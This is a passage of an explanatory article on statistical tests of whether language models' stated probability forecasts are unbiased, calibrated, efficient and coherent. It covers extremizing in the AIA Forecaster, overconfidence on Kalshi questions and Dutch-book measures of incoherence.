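# Testing whether language model probability judgments are efficient and unbiased

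## What it means for a probability forecast to be unbiased and efficient

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of an uncertain event. A model asked whether a bill will pass this year may answer "30%". People now ask for such estimates about elections, court rulings, laboratory experiments and prices. A single outcome can hardly show whether an estimate was right, because events with a 30% chance should sometimes happen. Over many questions, however, the errors may follow a pattern, which suggests that the forecaster could have made better estimates with the information it already had. Economists have looked for such patterns in human forecasts since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to apply the same tests to language models.

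### Terms

A stated probability is the number a model gives for an event when asked, not one a researcher infers from the model's internals. The information set is all the information available to the forecaster when it gave the number. For a language model, this includes whatever it retained from training, the wording of the question, and any news articles or search results in the prompt. The forecast error is the outcome minus the stated probability, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% has an error of +0.7 if the event happened and −0.3 if it did not. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

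Forecasts are unbiased when their errors average zero, which is a weak requirement. Suppose a model gives 80% to fifty events and 20% to fifty others, and that 30 of the first group and 20 of the second happen. The average error (outcome minus forecast) is −0.2 in the first group and +0.2 in the second, so the model is unbiased even though both probabilities were off by 20 points. Calibration rules this out by requiring that about 30% of the events given 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability the model uses. Efficiency is stricter still. Forecasts are efficient when nothing in the information set predicts their errors.

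The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared forecast error. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. As Lu explains in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. A line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of an event, given what the forecaster knows, is q, and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

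q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses the information perfectly. The term (f − q)² is the avoidable error that tests of efficiency are meant to detect, and it is zero only when f equals q.

### Where the tests come from

Farmers and firms decide how much to produce before they know the price they will get, so a theory of markets needs some account of what they expect. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations centre on the prediction of the relevant economic theory, given the same information, and called such expectations "rational". Muth argued that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit by speculating in inventories or selling forecasts. The opportunity would disappear only once the firms' combined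 expectation matched the theory's prediction.

Muth did not claim that firms predict perfectly, or that the "scratch work of entrepreneurs" resembles a system of equations. Both disclaimers also apply to language models. A test of efficiency evaluates a forecaster's probabilities, not how it produced them, and an efficient forecaster may still be wrong often if it has little information.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) supplied an early statistical test in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They fitted a straight line relating outcomes to forecasts and checked whether it had an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Most of the American business forecasts they examined for 1953 to 1963 failed the test, largely because the forecasters had underestimated consumption and national output. Economists still use the test, for example in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward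 the Target?* (2025).

For Mincer and Zarnowitz a forecast was "efficient" if its errors had no correlation with the forecast itself. They noted that Muth's rationality demands more, namely the use of all available information. The broader sense is the one in use here, and it makes the choice of information matter a great deal. Fama (1970), writing about financial markets, called a market efficient when prices "fully reflect" available information, and sorted the tests by what counts as available: past prices only, all public information, or private information as well. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, made a similar move for forecasters and tested a weak form in which the information set holds only the forecaster's own past forecasts. Even that was too much for the forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices in the study. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions had a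 positive correlation, so that a forecaster who had just moved up was likely to move up again. (A revision is the new forecast minus the previous forecast for the same question.)

The logic common to all this fits in two lines. Write Y for the outcome, p for the stated probability and I for the information set. If the forecaster uses the information fully, then

E[Y | I] = p, and so E[Y − p | I] = 0.

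In words, the expected error is zero whatever the information happens to be. Take any item z that the forecaster had, such as yesterday's market price, and regress the errors on it, that is, fit the line

error = a + b·z + remainder.

For an efficient forecaster, a and b differ from zero only by chance. In *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, Runkle and Keane likewise explain that one can test whether forecasts are rational by checking whether their errors are predictable.

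Because the forecast p is part of what the forecaster knew, an efficient forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster is also unbiased, but an unbiased forecaster need not be calibrated, and a calibrated forecaster need not be efficient.

### Calibrated forecasts with predictable errors

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to each of 100 events, and 30 of them happen. The forecasts are unbiased, and they are calibrated at 30%, the only probability the model gave. Suppose also that 50 of the prompts mentioned an official announcement relevant to the event. Of those 50 events, 25 happened, compared with 5 of the other 50.

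| Prompt | Events that happened | Mean error at 30% | Brier score at 30% | Better forecast | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an announcement | 25 of 50 | +0.2 | 0.29 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Does not | 5 of 50 | −0.2 | 0.13 | 10% | 0.09 |
| All | 30 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 50% or 10% | 0.17 |

The announcement was in the prompt, and it predicts the forecast errors. Regressing the error on a variable that equals 1 when the prompt mentions an announcement gives an intercept of −0.2 and a slope of +0.4. The slope's standard error is about 0.08, so chance is a poor explanation. Forecasts of 50% with an announcement and 10% without one would have cut the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. This reduction of 0.04 equals the square of the 0.2 by which each forecast was off. A calibration chart would not have shown this pattern, because it groups forecasts by stated probability, and every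 forecast here was the same.

If the prompts did not contain the announcement and the model had no other way of learning about it, the same 100 forecasts would be efficient, with the same Brier score of 0.21. Efficiency depends on the information the forecaster had as well as on the forecasts, so we can't judge it from the forecasts and their Brier score alone.

The example also relies partly on hindsight, because the figures of 50% and 10% come from outcomes the model did not have. A careful tester estimates the correction on one batch of questions and tries it on another, to see whether the model could have learned the pattern. Economists dispute whether human forecasters could have learned from the patterns in their own errors. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* accepts that a large literature has found predictable errors in surveys of expectations,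 but argues that forecasters do not keep making the same ones. The errors change as the economy changes in ways that no one could foresee, so forecasters who make them may still be rational.

Human forecasts show a pattern similar to the announcement case. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. In that analysis, crowd forecasts generally matched the observed rates of events but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters know a question's subject before they make a forecast, so if the bias in an area is stable, the subject alone predicts part of the error.

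Tests of language models come in five kinds, which differ in what they relate to what:

- Error on forecast: the stated probability itself predicts the error, for example because forecasts sit too close to 50%.
- Error on other information: something else the forecaster had, such as a market price, predicts the error.
- Error on revision: later errors lie in the direction of the last revision, a sign of underreaction to news, or against it, a sign of overreaction.
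- Update on prior belief: the opinion already held predicts which way the next update will go, although a rational forecaster's expected next probability equals its present one.
- Total movement of beliefs: over a whole series of forecasts, the probabilities swing more, or less, than the uncertainty they resolve can justify.

### What a tester has to assume

Each of these is a joint test because it also depends on the assumptions that the forecaster had the information in question and that the recorded number measures the forecaster's belief. A test may therefore fail because one of these assumptions is false, even if the forecaster is unbiased and efficient.

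Whether price forecasts pass a test of rationality can depend heavily on the data and methods used. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not reject rationality for a panel of professional forecasters, although most earlier studies had rejected it. They gave four reasons for the difference. They used individual forecasts instead of averages. They compared forecasts with the first published figures, because statistical offices later revise their data and forecasters should not be held responsible for the revisions. Their subjects had an economic incentive to report what they actually expected. Finally, they allowed for one surprise throwing off many forecasters at once, which makes forty similar errors much weaker evidence than forty independent ones.

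The information set is harder to determine for a language model because nobody can list what the model retained from its training text. A tester who wrongly assumes the model retained a fact may judge an efficient forecaster to be inefficient. Leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model through training data or search results, can be mistaken for forecasting skill. Information in the prompt, like the announcement above, is the safest to test because the model certainly had it.

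The recorded probability may change when a model is asked the same question twice, and this random variation can look like a failure of rationality. Training also creates incentives. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that grading answers as right or wrong after a model's initial training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Keane and Runkle could point to forecasters who had a reason to report their expectations accurately, but people testing language models cannot assume that the models have such a reason.

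### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and machines, has published the prompt its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt tells the model it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and gives it the question, some background, the rules for deciding the outcome, a summary of the news and the date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and a scenario for each outcome. It must end with a line of the form "Probability: ZZ%".

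The prompt also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Such advice changes the answers, so testing them tests the model and prompt together. Lu found that OpenAI's o3, given the same news articles, had a Brier score of 0.14 when asked directly and 0.20 when asked to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the result. Lu averaged five answers to each question to reduce noise.

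*Hearsay or Fact?* cites a finding that when models rate their confidence in an answer, most ratings fall between 80% and 100% and are multiples of five. A model that rounds to the nearest five loses a little information, but an error of two percentage points adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

A researcher can also bypass the wording and read token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses these for multiple-choice questions by keeping only the probabilities of the four answer letters and rescaling them to sum to one. The same can be done with "Yes" and "No". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a cross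 between reading and asking. The model is about to write its confidence as a decimal and has got as far as "0."; the researcher takes the probabilities P(d) of the ten possible next digits and computes

c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the digit 2 and 0.5 to the digit 3, the result is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.30. This average reflects the probabilities of both digits, whereas the model's written answer would include only one of them.

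Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before them, so they may be a less direct view of what a model believes than they appear. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five small open models had given to factual questions and measured the probability of each answer's tokens in different contexts, keeping the answers and the grading fixed. The answers scored 0.149 on average after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the scores were below the models' actual accuracy in 18 with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. A researcher could thus have reported either underconfidence or overconfidence from the same answers, and tests of forecasts are meant to establish which is present. The score is an average over the tokens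 of a free-form answer, which need not behave like a probability of being right. The probabilities in a choice between "Yes" and "No" may behave more like one.

Sometimes a researcher can't ask for a model's probability or read it off directly, for instance halfway through the model's written reasoning. The researcher can then give the text so far to a second model and ask what probability the reasoning supports. This shows how the forecast develops, but it also introduces the second model's errors. Its estimate will be affected if it has information about the question that the text leaves out, or if it treats confident prose as strong evidence. Only the number a model gives when asked is a stated probability in the sense defined above.

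### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human ones. Metaculus compares them in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

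Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws its questions from prediction markets and statistical series. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that in November general-purpose models were only about six months behind such specialised systems.

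None of this settles whether the forecasts are efficient. A Brier score is the sum of avoidable error and error that no one with the same information could remove, so two forecasters with equal scores may differ in how much of their error was avoidable. The model in the announcement example scored 0.21 and would have beaten a rival at 0.22, even though it ignored a fact in its prompt. Matching human forecasters is also weak evidence of efficiency, since Nordhaus and others found predictable errors in professionals' forecasts.

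ForecastBench gives a more direct hint of inefficiency, because forecasters see the current market price on many of its market questions. A forecaster that used the price efficiently would score at least as well as the price on average, since it could always repeat it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August 2026 and found that 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price they were given. This count overstates the evidence, because the forecasters answered overlapping questions and a few surprising outcomes could have hurt many of them together. Once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, no forecaster clearly beat the price. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest.

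## Forecasts too close to 50 per cent: the AIA Forecaster

The simplest test of efficiency needs only forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster's errors can be predicted from its forecasts, a fixed rule for adjusting those forecasts would have improved them. In November 2025, a team at the investment firm Bridgewater reported such a rule for its AI forecasting system. Moving every probability away from 50% made the forecasts more accurate, and the team concluded that language models hedge.

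### Fitting a line to forecasts and outcomes

Written out, the Mincer–Zarnowitz line is

outcome = a + b · forecast + remainder,

with a = 0 and b = 1 for an efficient forecaster. Subtracting the forecast from both sides gives the error-on-forecast test, error = a + (b − 1) · forecast + remainder. Testers check a and b together because neither means much alone. Suppose a model gives 40% to events that happen 30% of the time, and 60% to equally many events that happen 70% of the time. The line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.5. The intercept looks like a huge bias, yet the errors average zero. It only describes where the line would be at a forecast of 0%, which the model never gave.

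A straight line also suits probabilities badly, since this one would turn a forecast of 80% into 110%. The log-odds version avoids that:

log-odds of the event = a + b · log-odds of the forecast.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used this form to study prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so the intercept here shows whether events forecast at 50% happen more or less than half the time. The slope b shows whether forecasts are too close to 50% (b above 1, underconfidence) or too far from it (b below 1, overconfidence).

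| Intercept a | Slope b | True rate at a stated 30% | At 50% | At 70% | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 19% | 50% | 81% | Too close to 50% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 38% | 50% | 62% | Too far from 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 49% | 69% | 84% | Too low throughout |

Platt scaling means estimating a and b on resolved questions and applying them to new forecasts. Extremizing is the special case where a is zero and b is greater than 1.

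Forecasts on related questions tend to go wrong together, and the standard errors need to account for this. One of Bridgewater's test sets has 1,610 questions, but they come from 322 markets, each with forecasts for five dates and a single outcome. If the errors within a market have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average error is about twice what a calculation assuming 1,610 independent questions would give (√(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 2.05). Clustered standard errors account for the correlation by treating each group of related forecasts as one unit, which can change conclusions. Le found that calibration slopes differed widely by topic, time to resolution and trade size, but with errors clustered by event, roughly half of that variation was estimation noise.

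### How the system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs mainly on OpenAI's o3 model. Ten agents work on each question separately. Each chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again if necessary before giving a probability. A supervisor agent then reads the ten lines of reasoning, looks for disagreements (over a base rate, for example) and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten agents' forecasts only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the revision.

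The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying gives 1.468, and converting back gives

1 / (1 + e^−1.468) = 0.813,

or about 81%. By the same rule 30% becomes 19%, 95% becomes 99.4%, and 50% stays where it is.

The scores below are for a set of 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
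| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| After multiplying log-odds by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster, uncorrected | 0.1110 |

The correction improved the score more than the averaging or the supervisor did, and without it the system would have done slightly worse than the superforecasters. The final difference between the system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). On the 1,610 market questions, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

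### What a multiplier above one means

Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The gain from the correction therefore implies that the uncorrected forecasts were, on the whole, much too close to 50%. Their errors (outcome minus forecast) were predictable, since they were positive on average for forecasts above 50% and negative for those below.

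Alur and colleagues also found that, in hindsight, the best multiplier would have been 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%. The exact value deserves little weight, because a correction fitted to the same questions, leaving out one at a time, scored 0.1071, hardly better than the 0.1076 from √3. A correction fitted to an older set of forecasting questions provides stronger evidence. It scored 0.1104 on the new set, against 0.1140 for the uncorrected average, so someone with a record of earlier forecasts could have learned part of the pattern in advance. The model itself may not have been able to, since it has no list of its past forecasts and their outcomes available to it.

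The superforecasters' median forecasts also improved after a correction, with a best multiplier of 1.72. If a multiplier above one proved that language models hedge, it would also prove that the best human forecasters do. The system still beat the superforecasters when both sets of forecasts were corrected.

### Averaging can produce the same pattern

An average of forecasts can be underconfident even if every forecaster is calibrated. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give an example with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one separate flip. An expert who sees heads should forecast a 2/3 probability of heads on the next flip. If both see heads, both forecast 2/3, so their average is also 2/3. But together they have seen two heads in two flips, and the right forecast from that evidence is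 3/4.

In log-odds, 2/3 is 0.693 and 3/4 is 1.099, a ratio of 1.58. When the experts see different results, their average is 50%, which is correct. A log-odds regression on the averages would therefore find a slope of 1.58 and an intercept of zero, even though neither expert hedged. The superforecaster baseline combined about eight people per question, who presumably knew different things, so its multiplier of 1.72 doesn't necessarily mean that any of them was too cautious.

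Alur and colleagues took √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden, but their rule differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem's rule moves the average away from the prior, the probability before anyone has seen any evidence:

new forecast = prior + d · (average − prior).

The recommended d is 1.29 for two forecasters and about 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 only as the number of forecasters tends to infinity. Suppose an event has a prior of 10% and ten forecasts average 30%. The theorem's rule raises the forecast to about 42%, because the average is above the prior. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by √3 instead lowers the forecast to 19%. The theorem therefore gives little support for Bridgewater's rule, which has to be justified by its results. Neyman and Roughgarden also note that little or no extremizing is best when forecasters' information overlaps heavily, as it may for ten runs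 of the same model.

In the published scores, averaging reduced the mean squared error from 0.1182 to 0.1140. This gain of 0.0042 equals the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average, which puts a typical agent only roughly 6 or 7 percentage points from the average. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) measured a similar spread for an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On market questions, repeated runs had an average standard deviation of 9 points, or 3 points when the agent kept a running summary of its evidence.

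Now suppose that each of Bridgewater's agents was calibrated. If V is the variance of one agent's forecasts across questions, the covariance between those forecasts and the outcomes is also V. Averaging leaves the covariance alone but cuts the variance of the forecasts by 0.0042. The slope of the ordinary Mincer–Zarnowitz line would then be

b = V / (V − 0.0042).

If forecasts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 25 to 35 percentage points, b is between 1.04 and 1.07. Correcting such a slope would improve the Brier score by at most about 0.0003, while the actual correction improved it by about 0.005. Most of the system's underconfidence was therefore probably already present in the single runs, rather than caused by averaging them. This calculation is indirect, because Alur and colleagues fitted their multipliers to the combined forecasts. Estimating the slope on single runs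 would settle the question.

Failed runs can also pull an average towards 50%. Murphy's system counts a run that produces no forecast as 50%. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the average drops to 86%. A tester who didn't know about the failure would wrongly conclude that the model was overcautious.

Alur and colleagues illustrate hedging with two answers from o3, but neither is strong evidence. In one, the model forecast a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise within a month. The index rose, but the forecast was reasonable because the historical rate was about 61%. In the other, the model estimated that a swimming record had a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week, then lowered its forecast that the record would survive the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. This hedging worsened its Brier score by less than 0.001. The largest gains from the correction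 came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

The team suspects that training on human ratings causes the hedging. This is plausible if raters penalise confident mistakes, but the team did not compare models before and after such training.

### Overconfidence on 300 Kalshi questions

At almost the same time, Nel (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Nel tested five models, without search access, on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. All five seemed overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes". GPT-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.433, far worse than always answering 50%.

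Most of these scores are probably wrong. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, then the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to 69 questions, but 299 of its 300 recorded probabilities were above 50%. The most likely explanation is that it gave its confidence in its own answer, so "no" with 95% confidence was recorded as a 95% chance of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same mismatch, with 96 "yes" answers and 257 probabilities above 50%, and so do the Qwen and Kimi models.

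Some overconfidence remains even after accounting for this objection. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80%, but only 65% of its answers were right. When its confidence was above 90%, 28% of its answers were wrong. That is a serious fault, but Nel's calibration table suggests a much larger one, since only 34% of the events in its top group happened.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave 109 "yes" answers and 123 probabilities above 50%, so it seems to have followed the instructions. A straight line fitted to its ten groups of forecasts has an intercept of 0.13 and a slope of 0.61, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the questions are independent. On that line, events the model gave a 95% chance happen about 71% of the time. Multiplying this model's log-odds by √3 would have made its forecasts worse.

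### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but other evidence bears on the likely causes.

Missing information is one possible explanation. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed soon afterwards, it scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without. Calibrated forecasts have an expected score of 0.25 or better, so without search the system must have given many confident forecasts that turned out wrong. A model could easily make such errors if it does not allow for how much may have changed since its training.

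Lack of search doesn't always have this effect. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave Claude and Qwen models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other information. For Claude Opus, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was only 0.012 on questions resolved after June 2025. Nel's table gives a corresponding figure of about 0.020 for Claude Opus 4.5, but chance alone would produce about 0.007 with ten groups and 300 questions, so the miscalibration may have been similar in size in the two studies. Li and colleagues call the Claude models' forecasts hedged because the models' errors rose and fell together across questions, but models that give similar forecasts will share their errors whether they hedge or not.

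The same forecaster can be too close to 50% on some kinds of questions and too extreme on others, so the mix of questions can change which fault a test finds. In Le's data, Kalshi prices for political events were too close to 50%, with slopes as high as 1.83, while weather prices in the last two days before resolution were too extreme, with slopes from 0.69 to 0.97. A flexible curve fitted to past outcomes converted a price of 75 cents to a probability of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Sports made up 28% of Nel's questions and politics 18%, while ForecastBench mixes market questions with questions about statistical series.

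Murphy found a similar split within ForecastBench, where the forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistical series. The DBnomics result may be weak evidence about language models, because in Murphy's main configuration a simple statistical method, not a language model, answered those questions.

Prompting may matter too. Nel's prompt made the model choose a side before giving a number, which could push the number away from 50%. Nel used only this prompt, so the effect of its wording is unknown, and did not average several answers. Alur and colleagues found that simple prompt changes did little to reduce hedging.

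The model's generation explains less. Murphy's newer Gemini agent did not show the shift from hedging to overconfidence that one might infer from comparing o3 with the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Platt scaling gave the agent no statistically clear gain on 791 outcomes from late 2025, so there was no firm evidence that the slope was above or below one. This was despite a test that favoured the correction, since forecasts for the same question at other dates could be used to fit it. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, the correction added 0.7 points on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), or 1.5 points when the model could not see a market price. The √3 correction added about 0.7 points on the same scale.

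These results suggest that whether forecasts are too close to 50 per cent depends more on the mix of questions and access to news than on any fixed tendency of language models to hedge. A multiplier estimated for one system on one set of questions may therefore make forecasts worse for other systems or questions.

### Probabilities that are too low

Multiplying log-odds cannot correct a directional bias. If a model gives 30% to events that happen half the time, its forecasts should be higher, but extremizing would lower them to 19%.

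Early language models had a bias of this kind. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on events from Google's internal play-money prediction market. They concluded that the model tended to assign low probabilities to most events. A forecaster with this bias may give 30% to an event and 30% to its negation, although the two probabilities must sum to 100%.

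A habit of giving low probabilities can look like skill, because most questions in such collections resolve "no". If 80% do, a constant forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.16. Pratt and colleagues therefore also computed the score separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and averaged the two. The constant forecast then scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. This adjustment reveals blanket pessimism, but it also penalizes a forecaster who knows that most such events don't happen.

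Current models still give probabilities that are too low in some settings. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of up to 16 related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain cell line. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the true one higher about three times in four. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but in the log-odds regression it would show up mainly in the intercept.

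Part of the bias may come from the design of the test. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true, but a biologist might reasonably expect most combinations of drug, gene and cell line to show no effect, so starting from a low probability is not an error for a forecaster who doesn't know about the selection. When Igoe and colleagues tested this by telling the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the models became worse at ranking the hypotheses. Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error, but estimating the correction required the true answers.

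## Errors that a model's other answers or a market price would have predicted

Rescaling a model's forecasts uses only those forecasts. A tester can also compare a forecast with other information, such as the model's answer to a related question or a prediction market price. With related answers, the tester can prove that a model is inefficient before anyone knows the outcome. Prices are harder to interpret because the models never saw them in several of the main experiments.

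### Two answers that cannot both be right

Suppose a model gives 40% to an event and, when asked separately, 50% to the event not happening. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 90%. Adding 5 percentage points to each lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005, whether or not the event happens.

| | At 40% and 50% | At 45% and 55% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.005 |
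| Event does not happen | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.005 |

Write p for the probability of the event, r for the probability of its negation and Y for the outcome. The two forecast errors add up to

(Y − p) + (1 − Y − r) = 1 − p − r,

which does not depend on Y. In the example it is 0.1. If both forecasts were efficient, each error would average zero given what the model knew, and so would their sum. Since the sum is certain to be 0.1, at least one forecast is inefficient, and the tester doesn't need the outcome to say so. In general, splitting a gap of s equally between the two answers lowers the summed squared error by s²/2.

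The argument does not show which answer is wrong. If the true chance is 40%, the first answer was exactly right and moving it to 45% makes it slightly worse, but the second answer improves by more than the first worsens.

This test also assumes that the model had the same information both times. That is usually reasonable when only the wording differs, although wording can itself be evidence, since people tend to ask about things that might happen. The standard is also demanding, because an efficient forecaster must notice every logical connection between questions.

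Passing such a test proves little. A forecaster that always says 50% never contradicts itself about an event and its negation.

### Measuring incoherence by a guaranteed profit

Probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that incoherent probabilities are exactly those that allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. For example, a bettor might pay 0.40 for a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and 0.50 for one that pays 1 if it doesn't. The pair costs 0.90 and always pays 1, so the profit is 0.10, or 0.05 per unit staked if each contract counts as one unit.

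Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the largest such profit to measure incoherence. For bets b₁, b₂ and so on, whose sizes add up to at most 1, they computed

largest over all bets of [ smallest over all outcomes of Σ bᵢ · (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ) ],

where a negative b is a bet against the event. This number has a second meaning that is easier to picture. It equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. In the example that is 5 percentage points, the move from 40% to 45% and from 50% to 55%.

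Their main model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They drew 100 stock-date pairs from the months after the release and, for each pair, gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and the model gave a probability for each in a separate session.

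The mean guaranteed profit was 0.2067% of the stake. It was at least 0.1% on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.5% on 15 and at least 1% on 6. Rounding could account for no more than 0.005%. In one of the worse cases, the model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two sum to only 78.33%.

These profits prove inefficiency, but the amount they prove for this model is very small. A mean of 0.002067 corresponds to adjustments of about 0.2 percentage points. A guaranteed profit of x guarantees that the Brier score can be reduced by at most x² per question, so even a 1% profit guarantees a reduction of no more than 0.0001. The model may have had much more avoidable error than this, but detecting it requires more than logic.

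Andrews and Sarkar put the same 14 questions to 14 other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, which they had chosen as their main model partly because it looked coherent in early trials on other data. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.1994, and some of its answers would have had to move by about 20 points to become coherent. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. More coherent models tended to have better Brier scores (the rank correlation was 0.91), although some of the newer models may have seen the period's stock returns in training, which would have improved their accuracy.

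When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently apply the rules of probability when it saw the questions together, but it did not work through the related questions when it saw only one. Measurement noise is not the main cause of the incoherence. When they asked every question five times, 95% of the answers were the same each time, and averaging the five helped only modestly.

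The guaranteed profit was larger when questions covered two stocks at once or longer chains of days. Part of this increase is automatic, since adding questions to a set cannot lower the profit, but the effect remained when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed and varied only how tightly logic connected the questions.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also increased incoherence, in some cases tenfold. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the user said "my gut says the probability is around 70%". This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the note appeared with every question, so the user gave 70% to an event in one session and 70% to its opposite in another. A forecaster that gave the user's opinion any weight could produce incoherent answers across sessions without misusing the information it had in each. A remark that the user had drunk coffee that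 morning is a cleaner test, and it also raised incoherence significantly.

### Does coherence go with accuracy?

The idea of testing forecasts by their coherence is older. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a 2023 proposal by Fluri and two colleagues into ten checks with a common measure, also based on guaranteed profit. Some checks are simple. An event and its negation must sum to 100%, and two wordings of one question must get the same answer. Others involve conditional probabilities. For events A and B,

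P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

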